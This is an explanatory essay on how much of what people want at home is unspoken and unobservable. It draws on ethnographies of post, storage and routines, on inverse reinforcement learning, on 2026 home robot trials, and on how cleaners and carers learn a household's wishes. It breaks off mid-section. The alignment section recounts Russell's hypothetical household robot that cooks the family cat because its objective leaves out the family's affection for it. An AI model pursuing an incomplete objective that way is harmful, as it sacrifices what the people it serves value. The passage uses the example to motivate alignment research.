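# How much of what people want at home goes unspoken and cannot be learned by watching

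## What is an unspoken want, and what would it take to recover it?

An unspoken want is something a person would choose or approve of for their home but has not told anyone. Homes are full of such wants, about which towel is for the dog, how far the bedroom door stands open at night, or whether yesterday's newspaper on the sofa counts as rubbish. Someone who lives alone seldom needs to state them, but a cleaner, carer, new partner or robot helping in the home has to act on them without being told. Several fields have studied parts of this problem. Ethnographers record what people do at home and how they explain it, psychologists test how well couples predict each other's choices, and computer scientists build machines that infer goals from behaviour. No single study has measured how much of what people want at home is both unspoken and impossible to learn by watching, so any estimate has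 to combine findings from these fields.

A small example shows how much a helper can lack. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, a paper on teaching household robots through smart glasses, describe a user who tells a robot to "put my cup back". The robot can recognise the cups on the table. It does not know which one to pick up or where to put it. Suppose there are three cups and four cupboards. That already makes twelve ways to carry out the order, and the robot needs to know a good deal besides:

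- who is speaking, and which cup that person calls "mine"
- whether they have finished with it
- whether to wash it first, and if so by hand or in the machine
- whether "back" means where the cup stood this morning or where it normally lives
- which shelf, and which way up
- whether it may move the other cups to get at this one
- which of these mistakes the owner would shrug off and which would annoy them

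The list includes both facts (who owns the cup) and wants (which shelf it goes on), and the robot needs the facts to apply the wants. Hu and colleagues group both under "personalized object knowledge" and argue that models trained on images and text cannot reliably infer it from an object's appearance.

### Why people leave wants unsaid

People often leave a want unspoken because it seems too obvious to mention. The philosopher Paul Grice observed in the 1970s that speakers in a cooperative conversation give about as much information as the listener needs, and "put my cup back" is a complete instruction to a partner of twenty years. But speakers can misjudge what is obvious to the listener. Hu and colleagues point out that what is self-evident to a user may be unknown to a robot, and that users may leave out their own habits until a question brings them to mind.

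Other wants are hard to put into words. A man tugs at a bedspread each morning until it hangs properly, but if someone asks him what "properly" means, he can say little more than "straight". He isn't hiding anything, and he could correct a helper's attempt at once, even though he couldn't have written the instructions. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge" for what people show in their actions but cannot readily state.

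Residents could state some wants but prefer to keep them private. Someone may not want anyone to open the drawer with the hospital letters, but saying so would draw attention to it. People also leave wants unspoken out of politeness. A couple who dislike a vase from a relative may put it on display before each of the relative's visits, so an observer who sees only the visits will wrongly conclude that they like it.

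Finally, the want may not exist yet. Most people have probably never considered whether a helper should fold their hand towels in halves or thirds. If someone asks, they will answer, but they may have formed the preference in response to the question, in which case there was no earlier want to recover.

These reasons overlap, and one person may keep quiet about the same drawer out of embarrassment one year and habit the next. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. For example, asking someone will establish which cup is whose but will reveal little about the bedspread.

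### Sorting wants by how a helper could learn them

To judge whether a helper can discover an unspoken want, three yes-or-no questions are more useful than knowing why the resident hasn't voiced it. Do most people share the want? Does it show in what the resident does? Could the resident state it if asked? If most people share the want, the other two answers hardly matter, because a helper can act correctly without learning anything about this particular home. That leaves five cases, one for widely shared wants and four for the rest.

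| Do most people share it? | Does it leave a trace? | Could the resident state it? | Example | How a helper could learn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Passports on the hall table are not rubbish | From knowing people in general |
| No | Yes | Yes | The blue cup lives on the shelf above the kettle | By watching or by asking |
| No | Yes | No | The bedspread has to hang in a certain way | By watching, over many mornings |
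| No | No | Yes | A dead husband's coat stays on its hook | By asking |
| No | No | No | The resident will hate the smell of a detergent she has never tried | By trying it and hearing the complaint |

The widow would leave the coat alone whether she wanted it there or had forgotten about it. An observer could watch the hook for a year without learning which is true, but asking her once would settle it. A helper that only watches therefore fails on both the coat and the detergent, while one that may also ask fails only on the detergent. Much of the disagreement about how far machines can learn what people want is about how many wants resemble the coat, how many the detergent, and how many the cup.

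The three questions are cruder than they look in the table. Whether a want leaves a trace depends on who is watching, for how long and in which rooms. Whether a resident can state it depends on how the helper phrases the question. Most importantly, whether most people share a want depends on how specifically it is described. Nearly everyone wants clean cups in a kitchen cupboard, far fewer want them in the cupboard left of the sink, and perhaps one household in the street wants them on the second shelf with the handles to the right. Homes will therefore seem much alike to an observer who records only cupboards, and unique to one who records shelves and handles. Wants have no natural unit, so a percentage of them means something only after somebody has fixed a list of questions.

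### Inferring wants from behaviour

The technical version of learning by watching is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers give a machine a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes or actions, and the machine learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published early algorithms for it in 2000.

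In the blue cup example, a resident finishes her coffee, walks past the cupboard beside the sink and puts the cup in another across the room. The machine has a list of candidate reward functions. Under one, the cup belongs across the room; under another, any cupboard will do and a shorter walk is better. For each candidate, the machine calculates what a person with those wants would probably do, allowing for some carelessness. Suppose the long walk has a 90% chance under the first candidate and a 10% chance under the second. One long walk then multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by nine, and a second, if it is independent of the first, brings the factor to 81.

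This method learns quickly, but it depends on the list of candidates. Suppose we add a third, that she would prefer the near cupboard but her flatmate has filled it with plates. This predicts the same long walk as the first candidate, so watching more walks won't let us tell the two apart. Mathematicians have worked out formally how far this kind of ambiguity extends. The method also needs an assumption about how closely people act on what they want.

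Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, saw this approach as a way around a serious obstacle. Nobody can write down everything they care about, and a capable machine that pursues an incomplete objective may sacrifice whatever its designers left out. In Russell's best-known example, a household robot has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty, and sees the cat. Its objective covers nutrition but not the family's affection for the cat, so it cooks the cat. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the main evidence. A robot that is unsure how much the family values the cat has a reason to check before cooking it. The evidence is also plentiful because, as Russell has remarked, much of what people have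 written is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it.

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues argued that a robot should not simply copy the wants it infers. In their example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that this person wants coffee and help them get it, rather than start wanting coffee for itself.

The cat is a persuasive example of an unspoken want, but it is an easy one to learn and belongs in the top row of the table. Almost any family would object, so a machine can learn this want from other families or from novels. Robot makers already draw on such general knowledge, and Rivière and Denain (2026) expect off-the-shelf language and vision models to play a growing part in deciding where objects belong (*Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI). But a machine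 can't learn from reading which shelf a particular woman uses for a particular cup. It needs evidence from her own home, so sparing the cat doesn't show that a robot can put the cup back.

### Four reference points

Measuring how much an observer has learned about a person requires a baseline to compare the observer's score with. For example, an invented resident, Ana, could answer 100 questions about her home, each with four possible answers. The questions would leave out everything she has already told someone. Others would then try to predict her answers.

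Someone who guesses at random gets about 25 right, which is chance. Someone who has never met Ana and gives whichever answer is most common in other households gets 55, the population baseline. A helper who has watched Ana for a month gets 70, the observer accuracy. When Ana goes through the list again a few weeks later, without seeing her earlier answers, she gives the same answer to 85, which is her self-consistency.

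A stranger could have scored 55 of the helper's 70 points, and watching Ana for a month added the other 15. Ana's self-consistency is 85, and the 15 points between the helper's score and hers are the unrecovered remainder, the wants that are stable, particular to Ana, and still unknown to the helper. Ana does not agree with herself on the last 15 questions, so it is hard to blame a helper for failing to predict them. A month of watching therefore recovered half of the 30 points between the stranger's score and Ana's self-consistency. If a study reports only that an observer scored 70%, readers cannot tell whether the observer learned a great deal about the person or nothing at all.

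These subtractions are approximate, partly because self-consistency is not a strict ceiling on a helper's accuracy. Suppose Ana gives her usual answer to a two-answer question 90% of the time and, at random, the other answer 10% of the time. Two of her answers will then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), but a helper who always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time. Self-consistency can also overstate the ceiling, since Ana may remember her first answer and repeat it to be consistent.

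### Home robots in late 2026

Until recently it hardly mattered that a robot did not know where a cup goes, because it could not reliably pick one up. This is changing, though unevenly. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain judged laundry folding and tidying to be the household tasks closest to real deployment, with cooking much further off. They identified the main bottleneck as generalisation, the ability to cope with new objects and rooms, since no one wants to retrain a robot after buying a different duvet. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) reported that by July Weave Robotics was selling a wheeled, fingerless robot that folds laundry and tidies up for $7,999. Its rival 1X is taking pre-orders for a humanoid, NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners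 can book a remote human expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. The expert has common sense but presumably has no more information than the robot about where a particular family keeps its cups.

On 17 September, Adcock (2026), chief executive of the robot company Figure, announced that it had tested its humanoids in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without any new training. The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere but had not practised in these homes or with the toys, towels and bedding used in the test. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, the same design completed 35, or about 8%, though Figure's announcement gives 9%. The pretrained robots succeeded in 67% of trials with beds, 62%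 with towels and 40% with toys.

Figure scored the trials strictly. To pass, a robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, or fold four towels and place them in a basket, or bring two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet to the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. A Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, also says that there was no partial credit and that a single safety intervention by a human meant failure. Under rules this demanding, 56% is a real advance in movement and handling.

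Neither account, however, lists any resident's wishes among the criteria. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding for the test, people scattered the toys, and the rules set the same destination for them in every home. The company also used a single standard of neatness, grading folds by the distance between a towel's corners. The 56% is therefore not comparable to Ana's 55 or 70, because it measures how often a robot could carry out instructions that someone had already written down in full. A resident who keeps her towels rolled on an open shelf would have had to redo all 87 successful towel trials.

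## What do studies of home life find that people know but do not say?

Every home has standards as particular as the ones Figure set for folded towels, but in an ordinary home nobody has written them down. Since the 1990s, some ethnographers have tried to learn these standards by watching people at home and talking to them about what they do. Many worked for technology companies or university computing departments that hoped to put computers in the home and had realised how little they knew about life there.

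Edwards and Grinter (2001), in *At Home with Ubiquitous Computing*, warned designers of smart homes that household routines are "subtle, complex, and ill-articulated, if they are articulated at all". They based this judgement on field studies and the history of household technology, and did not count anything. They also did not distinguish routines that people couldn't describe from those they had never needed to describe.

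### Where people put the post

The best-documented case is how families handle their post. In *Domestic Routines and Design for the Home*, Crabtree and Rodden (2004) studied 22 family homes across England and traced what happened to letters after they arrived. Whoever collected the post sorted it, and the others could tell what they had to do about each item from where it lay. A letter for one person went to their place at the kitchen table, their usual seat in the living room, or outside their bedroom door. Bills went at the front of the kitchen table, on a desk in the hall, or next to a bag that somebody would take out of the house. Letters that could wait went at the back of the table or on top of the stereo.

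Crabtree, Rodden and colleagues (2003), in *Finding a Place for UbiComp in the Home*, describe a couple they call Dave and Jane. Dave comes home to a postcard from relatives on holiday and a thank-you card from a weekend guest, and puts both at the front of the kitchen table. He doesn't have to tell Jane that they are there for her to read. She arrives some four hours later, notices them, takes them to the sofa and chats with Dave about them. Then she puts one on the mantelpiece and the other on the windowsill.

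The couple leave this unsaid because it is obvious to both of them, and either could probably explain it in a sentence. A camera over the kitchen table could also have caught most of it. After a few weeks, an observer would notice that letters at the front disappear within days while those at the back stay, and would see who picks up which. But the observer would have to look closely, because the front and back of the table are perhaps half a metre apart. A helper designed to keep surfaces clear would combine the two groups into one stack, leaving the kitchen looking neater but the bills mixed with the letters that could wait.

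Crabtree and Rodden suspect that every home has places of this kind, though not the same ones. If they are right, a helper can arrive expecting a place for post that needs attention and only has to find out where it is, which is much less to learn than the whole system.

### Routines that pass without comment

At three o'clock on a school day, Christine is about to collect her daughter when somebody knocks. She half opens the front door without checking who it is, says nothing, and goes back into the living room to finish what she was doing. By the time she comes out, her neighbour and sister-in-law Louise is walking slowly up the street, and they go on to the school together. On another day both front doors open at the same moment, nobody knocks, and Christine remarks on the good timing.

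The scene comes from *Unremarkable Computing* (Tolmie, Pycock and colleagues, 2002), for which one researcher took part in the lives of five households over a year, typically spending several weeks with each. The two women had never discussed their arrangement, in which whoever is ready first knocks and sets off, and neither waits if the other doesn't appear. A polite helper would get this wrong by greeting Louise, asking what she wanted and announcing a visitor.

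Here too the women say nothing because there is nothing to explain. A camera in the hall could pick up the pattern in a few weeks, since it recurs at the same time on the same days. The day without a knock would be especially informative, because it suggests that the women want to walk together and use the knock only to arrange it.

The same team recorded a case involving an alarm clock that is harder to interpret. Lucie, a translator who works from home, is at her desk at seven in the morning when an alarm goes off upstairs, where her children are asleep. She doesn't react. She finishes her passage, drinks her coffee, and then goes to the foot of the stairs to call them. The researcher beside her noted the alarm, but Lucie, who regularly commented on other things, didn't mention it. On film, someone who relies on a sound looks much like someone who has stopped hearing it. Watching more mornings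 would help only a little, because Lucie might well call the children at about that time even without an alarm. The best evidence would come from a day when the alarm failed to ring, but that could take a long time to happen.

Tolmie and colleagues insist that people are aware of these routines and can describe them perfectly well in an interview. This is an important qualification to Edwards and Grinter's remark, because it means researchers can learn about many ill-articulated routines by asking. They add that the details people pick out depend partly on the occasion for the question, so an answer given to an interviewer is not a complete record of the routine.

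For *Furthering the Development of Virtual Agents and Communication Robot Devices* (2023), a team at Loughborough University asked people from 15 households in the English East Midlands to imagine hiring a personal assistant and to describe a typical weekday to a recruitment agent, played by the researcher. One woman starts cooking breakfast when her partner takes the dog out. In another household, the end of a soap opera is the cue to begin the evening meal. One resident keeps football boots in a bag by the front door so as not to forget them.

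These researchers conclude that a household is easier to observe than the hospital settings they compare it with, and that people's stable habits allow an assistant to predict what they will do and when. They may well be right about timing, but they did not test any predictions, and the residents had told them why they did things as well as when. A camera would record the dog leaving and the pan going on the stove, and after enough mornings an assistant could connect the two. The camera would also record a bag of boots in the hall, but an assistant that had not been told why the bag was there might reasonably put it in a cupboard.

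### Things that nobody touches

For the doctoral thesis *Storing, Caring and Sharing* (Brunel University, 2011), Zarabi visited 15 families in London and Surrey over more than two years. Zarabi observed and interviewed them, toured their homes, and had them photograph their own tidying and storing for a week or two before going back to discuss the pictures. Many of the things the families explained hardly ever move.

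| What was in the home | What the resident said about it | Likely reason for silence | What a camera would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers in a playroom, in a pile up to a metre high | She doesn't read them, but her relatives like the property pages | Obvious to her | A growing pile, and now and then a visitor |
| A microwave, a video player and some tapes on a hall table | He wants to ask his friends before giving them to charity | Not yet decided | The same objects, week after week |
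| Books in a language their owner can't read | His parents gave them to him | Private, or nobody had asked | Books that nobody opens |
| A bedside drawer with its handles missing | It holds important papers, and visiting children can't open it | Obvious to her, or private | A broken drawer |
| Video cassettes on two different floors | Family recordings stay upstairs, where the children can't record over them | Obvious to her | Similar cassettes in two places |

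Zarabi did not ask people why they had never mentioned these things, so the third column is a guess. The second column is more important. Each explanation takes a sentence, so people can put this knowledge into words. But nearly all of it would be hard to learn from a camera, because a camera records what people do, and here they mostly do nothing. The books are a real example of the same kind as the dead husband's coat on its hook.

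They are also cases where knowing what most people want can mislead. A sensible stranger would recycle the newspapers and offer to mend the drawer. The stranger would also clear the hall table, which the owner did eventually want, but not yet. When Zarabi contacted the owner two years later, the microwave had gone to a friend and the video player and tapes to charity.

In a 2008 paper on clutter, Laurel Swan, Alex Taylor and Richard Harper studied how families deal with things that have no proper place. Zarabi's summary of the paper says that people sometimes arrange these things in neat piles and sometimes leave them in a mess, because there is always something that doesn't fit a category or needs more thought. If so, some of the clutter in a home is there because people have not yet decided what they want done with it.

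One mother in Zarabi's study says that things she will eventually throw away move from beside her to a cupboard, then to the loft at the next tidy, and then to the shed. She knows she will throw them away one day but not when. With sentimental things, she says, it depends on her state of mind. She had kept letters from her mother and friends in a box under the bed through five or six house moves. Then she brought back more letters and photographs from a trip to her home country, found she didn't want a bigger box, and threw away some of her mother's letters. Someone could have filmed every move of that box and still not have predicted that she would do this. Asking her a year earlier might not have helped either, because she had probably not decided yet.

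### A pile on a hall table

The most useful example in the thesis is a pile on top of a family's microwave. The mother leaves letters, catalogues, coupons, recipes, books and CDs there, sometimes for three weeks, and keeps anything with even a 1% chance of being useful. She treats the pile as both storage and a to-do list. Her husband thinks it is a mess and asks her to clear it, then asks again a couple of days later if she hasn't.

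When he has not dealt with papers, he stands them upright in a tray on his desk so that he can see there is work to do. He takes a neat tray to mean that there is none. A helper that laid the papers flat would remove his reminder of the unfinished work.

An invented example helps show what an observer could learn. Nadia and Tom have a table in the hall. On Monday Nadia leaves a gas bill there as a message to Tom to pay it, a voucher under her car keys as a reminder to give it to her sister, and a catalogue she might look at some time. Tom regards the whole pile as a mess.

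Tom picks up the bill on Tuesday and pays it. A camera that has seen him do this with a few other bills can easily learn that bills on the hall table are for him.

A helper can't learn from watching Nadia whether she needs the voucher. She won't see her sister until a week from Saturday, so every morning she lifts her keys and leaves the voucher where it is. She leaves the catalogue too. Suppose that on any given day she has a 95% chance of leaving alone a paper she needs, and the same chance of leaving alone one she has forgotten about. Each day the voucher stays put then multiplies the odds that she needs it by 0.95/0.95, which is one, so after ten days the odds are the same as on Monday. The keys are a clue, since people often put things they want to remember next to something they use every day, and one of the mothers Zarabi interviewed does this with vouchers for her cleaner. But that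 clue comes from knowing about people in general, not from the ten days of watching Nadia.

Tom would like the pile gone from the table, but he might throw away something Nadia needs, so he walks past it and looks as if he doesn't mind. After a fortnight he says something, which a microphone would pick up, but by then the want is no longer unspoken. He never states how large a pile he will put up with or for how long, and the helper gets evidence about that only when he loses patience.

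A helper could settle the voucher question in seconds by asking Nadia what the papers are for. If the helper asked both residents whether the table should be clear, they would give different answers, and how to handle that disagreement is a separate problem.

### Wants that are private or hard to put into words

Ethnographers are probably worst placed to find private wants. Zarabi first approached parents from a daughter's school. One withdrew just before the interview and another kept cancelling, so Zarabi turned to friends and then to friends of friends. Even they were often nervous at first and apologised for the state of their homes. Crabtree and Rodden had an easier time and argue that people soon have better things to do than worry about an observer. This could be true of people who let an observer in. But the families they studied also agreed where the cameras went and when they recorded,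 and in a later exercise, residents who did the filming themselves left out some details because of "sensitive household matters". People can keep private things off camera, and a household with something to hide can decline to take part.

The studies of post and storage contain surprisingly few wants that people really can't put into words, such as how a bedspread should hang. One possible example comes from Zarabi's study, in which a woman keeps her passport in a box but, after using it, may put it in a drawer with her clothes or in her jewellery box. "I really don't know the reason behind it," she says. But this doesn't seem to be tacit knowledge, because she wonders whether she is lazy or in a hurry, and later she looks for the passport in the box and can't find it. A machine that learned to put it with the jewellery would be copying a lapse that she finds inconvenient.

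When people seem unable to explain something, it may sometimes be because they haven't been asked a good question. Bell, Blythe and Sengers (2005), in *Making by Making Strange*, point out that even watching television is hard to describe, and suggest that the ethnographer has to get people to talk as if to someone from Mars. The invented job interview at Loughborough works in much the same way, because nobody expects a new assistant to know where anything goes.

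The anthropologist Sarah Pink has gone further than most in looking for knowledge that questions don't uncover. Pink and Leder Mackley (2013) study the "habitual, tacit, normally unspoken" side of life at home. In *Video and a Sense of the Invisible* (2012), they use video to study how a home looks and feels to the people in it. Laundry Lives' *Blended Practice*, an account of these methods, describes researchers following people through everyday chores to uncover what they know but do not verbalise. Film has a clear advantage over an interview here, because a resident can show the researcher something she could not have described. But unlike a fixed camera, the researcher follows the resident around, and the resident knows that she is showing somebody how she does things. In robotics terms, much of what the researcher gets is closer to demonstration than to everyday behaviour.

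### What a handful of homes can and can't establish

Ethnographers study a few homes and write about the most interesting things in them, such as a drawer that its owner keeps broken on purpose. For each such drawer, there may be hundreds of objects in the same home that any visitor could put away correctly, and none of these researchers counted them. Their studies can show that a kind of unspoken want exists, but not what share of a household's wants are of that kind.

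The ethnographers mostly agree. Tolmie and colleagues say they are not trying to measure how general the routines they describe are. Zarabi describes a common rule, which is to keep collecting data until the same themes recur. This is a reasonable way to find different kinds of behaviour, but it does not help estimate how common each kind is.

These samples are too small to show how common a practice is. If one home in ten has a certain practice, a random sample of five homes has a 59% chance of missing it (0.9 to the fifth power), and a sample of 15 has a 21% chance. If a practice turns up in one home out of 15, the usual 95% confidence interval for its frequency in the population runs from about 0.2% to 32%. The samples were also far from random. Zarabi's families were mainly friends and their contacts, most were middle class, and nearly all the mothers were of Iranian background. Crabtree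 and Rodden concentrated on communication partly because it mattered to computing, so we know much more about English families' letters than about other household matters, such as their towels.

These examples are also biased in a way that a larger sample would not fix. An unspoken want usually gets into an ethnography because somebody eventually explained it to the researcher, so wants that residents could explain will be over-represented, and those they concealed or could not express will mostly be missing. Nearly every example above turned out to be easy to explain, but that doesn't show that nearly all unspoken wants are.

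### Why the researchers also had to ask

Ethnographers uncover a great deal of what people leave unsaid by both watching them and talking to them. Often within a few visits, they learned what the knock meant, why the drawer had no handles and who the newspapers were for. The unspoken part of domestic life may therefore not be so hard to recover, but watching alone doesn't account for what they learned.

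Crabtree and Rodden come closest to a test. Sixteen of their families had up to five cameras at home for at least ten consecutive days a year over two years, and each camera recorded up to eight hours a day. At the full rate, a single home would have produced 800 hours of footage. The researchers concluded from the footage that post and telephone calls were worth studying, but found that it "limited our understanding" of how families organised them. In three households, they then asked residents to spend a week filming messages and letters coming in and going out, keep a log, and talk the material through with them. This produced between one and a half and two hours of tape about communication. Most of what the researchers report about the kitchen table came from that tape and the conversations.

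This comparison is suggestive but not clean. The researchers blamed the cameras' fixed positions and the gaps in the recording, and both would be smaller problems for a robot that moves around the house all day. They also changed several things at once, since residents in the second study chose what to film as well as explaining it. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better footage and how much from the explanations.

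Edwards and Grinter give a reason to think that better footage would not be enough. They separate a smart building's inferences into steps: from a sensor reading to a fact (this person is in the room), from several facts to a situation (these people are having a meeting), from the situation to an intention (she wants to share her notes), and from the intention to an action (send them). Errors build up, so if each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 66% of the time. The first steps have become far more reliable since 2001, and a modern system could read the expiry date on Nadia's voucher. Language models can also guess well what people generally do with vouchers. But if nobody moves the voucher, a sharper picture of it is no better evidence of what Nadia wants.

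Watching alone is sometimes enough. Tolmie and colleagues describe Michael, a web designer who needs to check a detail with John, a shopkeeper who isn't answering his phone. It is a quarter to ten, and Michael has noticed on his own visits to the local coffee shop that John usually has a coffee there before opening his shop at ten, so he walks round and finds him. Michael didn't need to know why John would be there. An observer can learn about wants in the same way when they show up as regular times and places, as with the three o'clock knock and probably much of the post.

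Asking people does not always settle what a habit means either. A woman in Zarabi's study says she leaves magazines on the floor when she has finished with them so that her partner knows he can put them away. Her partner, asked about the same magazines, says they probably stay there until he next clears the house, and doesn't mention a signal. Perhaps he responds to the signal without thinking about it, or perhaps he has never noticed it, and a film of the bedroom floor would not show which.

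None of these studies tested how much conversation adds by giving one researcher the footage and another the footage plus an hour with the family, then asking both to tidy the house. Nor did any of them have residents score a researcher's attempt to put things away, so we don't know how much of what residents know can be learned even by combining footage and conversation. Cleaners and carers come closest to taking such a test, because they have to act on a household's unstated standards and are told when they get them wrong.

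## How do paid cleaners and carers learn what a household wants?

A cleaner on her first morning in a family's house is the closest human parallel to a new household robot. She knows how to mop a floor and fold a towel, and she knows not to throw away a passport, but she doesn't know which shelf the family keeps its cups on. Unlike a robot, she also has to worry about losing the job over an unwelcome question or a careless mistake, so what she learns depends partly on how she and her employer get on.

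### How much employers explain

The American sociologist Mary Romero cleaned houses with her mother as a teenager. In *Maid in the USA* (1992), she recalls her humiliation at kneeling to scrub toilets while the owners gave her step-by-step instructions. The mothers in these families supervised her constantly. When she returned to cleaning as a graduate student, she chose only houses where the family would be out. For the book, she interviewed 25 Chicanas (women of Mexican descent born and raised in the United States) in Denver. They had between five months and 30 years of experience, according to ASU News' *Professor's body of scholarship is focus of Rutgers conference* (2012). Romero argues that such women try to control how they do the work and to turn their employers into clients who buy a service.

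Pierrette Hondagneu-Sotelo found a rather different pattern in Los Angeles in the 1990s (*Doméstica*, 2001). Most of the Latina workers wanted employers to deal with them more personally, while the employers wanted more distance (Hondagneu-Sotelo, *Narrating the New World Domestic Order*, 2006). This was truer of nannies than of cleaners. Her finding concerns personal contact rather than instructions, but an employer who keeps out of the way has few chances to explain anything. One employer, Karla Steinheimer, used to leave the house to escape her cleaner's "incessant questions", though the cleaner often wanted advice about her debts rather than the housework. After Steinheimer had a baby and hired a nanny, she made time to talk, because otherwise "you don't know what's going on".

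A worker may want to know what the job includes and still resent being told how to do it, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. On the website of Miami Girls, one domestic worker complains that employers ask for "some help around the house" and mention the patio, the fridge and the children only after she has agreed on a price. Her experience may be common, since 75% of respondents in a survey for Consumers' Checkbook's *How to Hire an Individual Housecleaner* had no explicit agreement with their cleaner about pay, duties or schedule.

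Some employers may say little about what they want because they don't think of themselves as employers. Romero (1999), in *Immigration, the Servant Problem, and the Legacy of the Domestic Labor Debate*, observes that employers rarely accept the role and describe hiring undocumented women as helping them. An employer who sees the job as a favour may not think to write a list of duties.

### What common sense covers on the first day

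None of these researchers followed a worker from her first day and scored what she got right. Any account of the order in which workers learn things is therefore inferred from interviews and field notes, and cannot be quantified.

Still, cleaners seem to manage a lot with little explanation. Karla's cleaner worked for the family for about ten years, although Karla and her husband preferred "very little contact". *Latina Immigrant Women and Paid Domestic Work* (Hondagneu-Sotelo, 1994) studied Mexican cleaners near San Francisco through interviews with 17 of them and time spent with cleaners at picnics and baby showers. Those who worked fast and had a car could clean two or even three houses a day. Many had started as assistants to a more experienced cleaner, and they traded advice on cleaning methods, pay and how to avoid talking to clients. Advice from a friend who has never seen the house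 can help only with what houses have in common. If most of what clients wanted differed from house to house, it is hard to see how cleaners could stay in business this way.

This argument is limited, because clients may tidy before the cleaner comes or put things right after she leaves. A cleaner can also avoid many decisions by lifting an object, dusting under it and putting it back. She doesn't need to know where it belongs, provided it was in the right place to begin with. Romero had to pick children's belongings up off the floor before she could vacuum, and the children acknowledged her only to ask where she had put their things. Anyone could tell that the things didn't belong on the floor, but that didn't help her work out where to put them.

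A worker's sense of what most people want also comes from the homes she has known, and it may not suit a client from another background. Leverton, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *‘You can’t just put somebody in a situation with no armour’*, studied English home care for people with dementia through 82 interviews and 100 hours of observation. One relative described a client who liked a certain type of food cooked in a certain way, and who refused the agency's help rather than have someone make her a vegetable stew with water and salt. The care worker may well have thought of this as a plain meal that nobody could object to.

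### What workers pick up over time

Carers have more chances to learn than cleaners who work in empty houses, because the client is there and the work is mostly about the client. For *Capturing Home Care Information Management and Communication Processes Among Caregivers*, Tennant, Allana and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people in Ontario who looked after older adults at home, six of them hired. The hired carers drew on their training, but also watched, read the notes in the home, and asked the client, the family and other carers. One of them asks colleagues what a client likes to do, asks the client's sibling what calms the client down, and asks the client, "You want me to do it this way or that way?"

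Notes help most when they concern a definite task. A nurse in the same study stuck lists of the client's morning, daytime and evening needs on the bathroom wall, and other carers thanked her for them. But another carer complained of reading that somebody had changed the sheets and taken the client to the toilet twice, with nothing about how the client felt.

Staff can also know a lot that nobody has written down. In a nursing home described in *New quality regulations versus established nursing home practice*, an aide helping a man to bed after dinner lowers his trousers before he lies down, puts a towel on the bedside stand and places two urine bottles on it. "I just know," she tells the researcher. The routine isn't written anywhere, but her knowledge isn't tacit, because she can explain it at once: he likes it that way, and he doesn't like the bottles to get too full. Some of what the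 staff know probably began as a request, because residents who can speak for themselves tell them how to place a pillow or style their hair.

If this aide left, her replacement would have to learn the routine again. Leverton and colleagues found that familiarity often depended on the same worker coming regularly, and that short visits and being given new clients at short notice made it harder to achieve. One client's first carer was new to the job, and his relative said that they had "learned what to do together". Nobody recorded how much of that learning came from watching the client and how much from talking.

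People who already know someone well can also learn more by watching them. For *Parents’ tacit knowledge of their child with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities*, researchers asked parents to film and explain their child's small reactions that they expected other carers to miss or misread. Another carer could see the movement in the film without knowing what it meant. If the child cannot explain it in words, the parent may be the carer's best source.

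Some researchers have tried to make asking clients what they want part of the job. Danilovich, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Health Interviewing Improves the Medicaid … Home Care Aide-Client Relationship*, trained American home care aides to interview clients using a card-sorting exercise. The 21 clients gave their preferences on five topics, including food and drink and the home environment. Cards have an advantage over an open question because a client can recognise a preference she would not have thought to mention. But someone has to choose the topics beforehand, and they may not cover a client's dislike of a particular detergent.

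### Correction, complaint and silence

A worker learns some of what a household wants only by making a mistake in front of someone who knows better. One woman in the Ontario study is with her husband for the last half hour of a carer's shift, and she steps in if the carer is standing somewhere that puts him at risk of falling. She says some carers like this and some don't. Her corrections are excellent evidence because they come at once and identify the mistake, but she has to be in the room to make them. She says she isn't sure whether, when she is away, carers do what she has asked.

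Cleaners in empty houses get less feedback of this kind, and an unhappy client may just stop calling. A cleaner might make 20 small decisions in one visit, about cushions, bins, towels and so on. If the client then stops calling, the cleaner can't tell whether one of those decisions was wrong, which one it was, or whether the client ran short of money.

The absence of complaints is weak evidence too. Suppose there is an even chance that the cleaner has put the towels on the right shelf, and a client who finds them on the wrong one mentions it one time in five. After one visit without a complaint, the chance that she chose the right shelf rises from 50% to about 56%, and after five it reaches about 75%. Even 75% is too high if clients are consistent, since someone who moved the towels without comment after the first visit will probably do the same after the fifth. The cleaner would learn more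 by looking at the shelves when she arrives, because finding the towels moved would show her where the client wants them.

Romero gives an example of feedback failing completely, this time from worker to employer. She stayed with a colleague in El Paso who had a 16-year-old live-in maid, Juanita. When Juanita told him about a leaking tap, he gave her a look of disdain. She was lonely and had decided not to come back after her day off, but she wasn't going to tell him why. He already believed that maids left because they were only working until they found a husband, and without a complaint from her he had no reason to change his mind.

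### Planning that leaves little trace

A cleaner usually arrives after someone has noticed that the house needs cleaning, decided what matters this week and bought the supplies. The sociologist Allison Daminger calls this kind of work cognitive labour and likens it to "project management for the household" in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Research about cognitive labor by Allison Daminger featured in ABC news* (2026).

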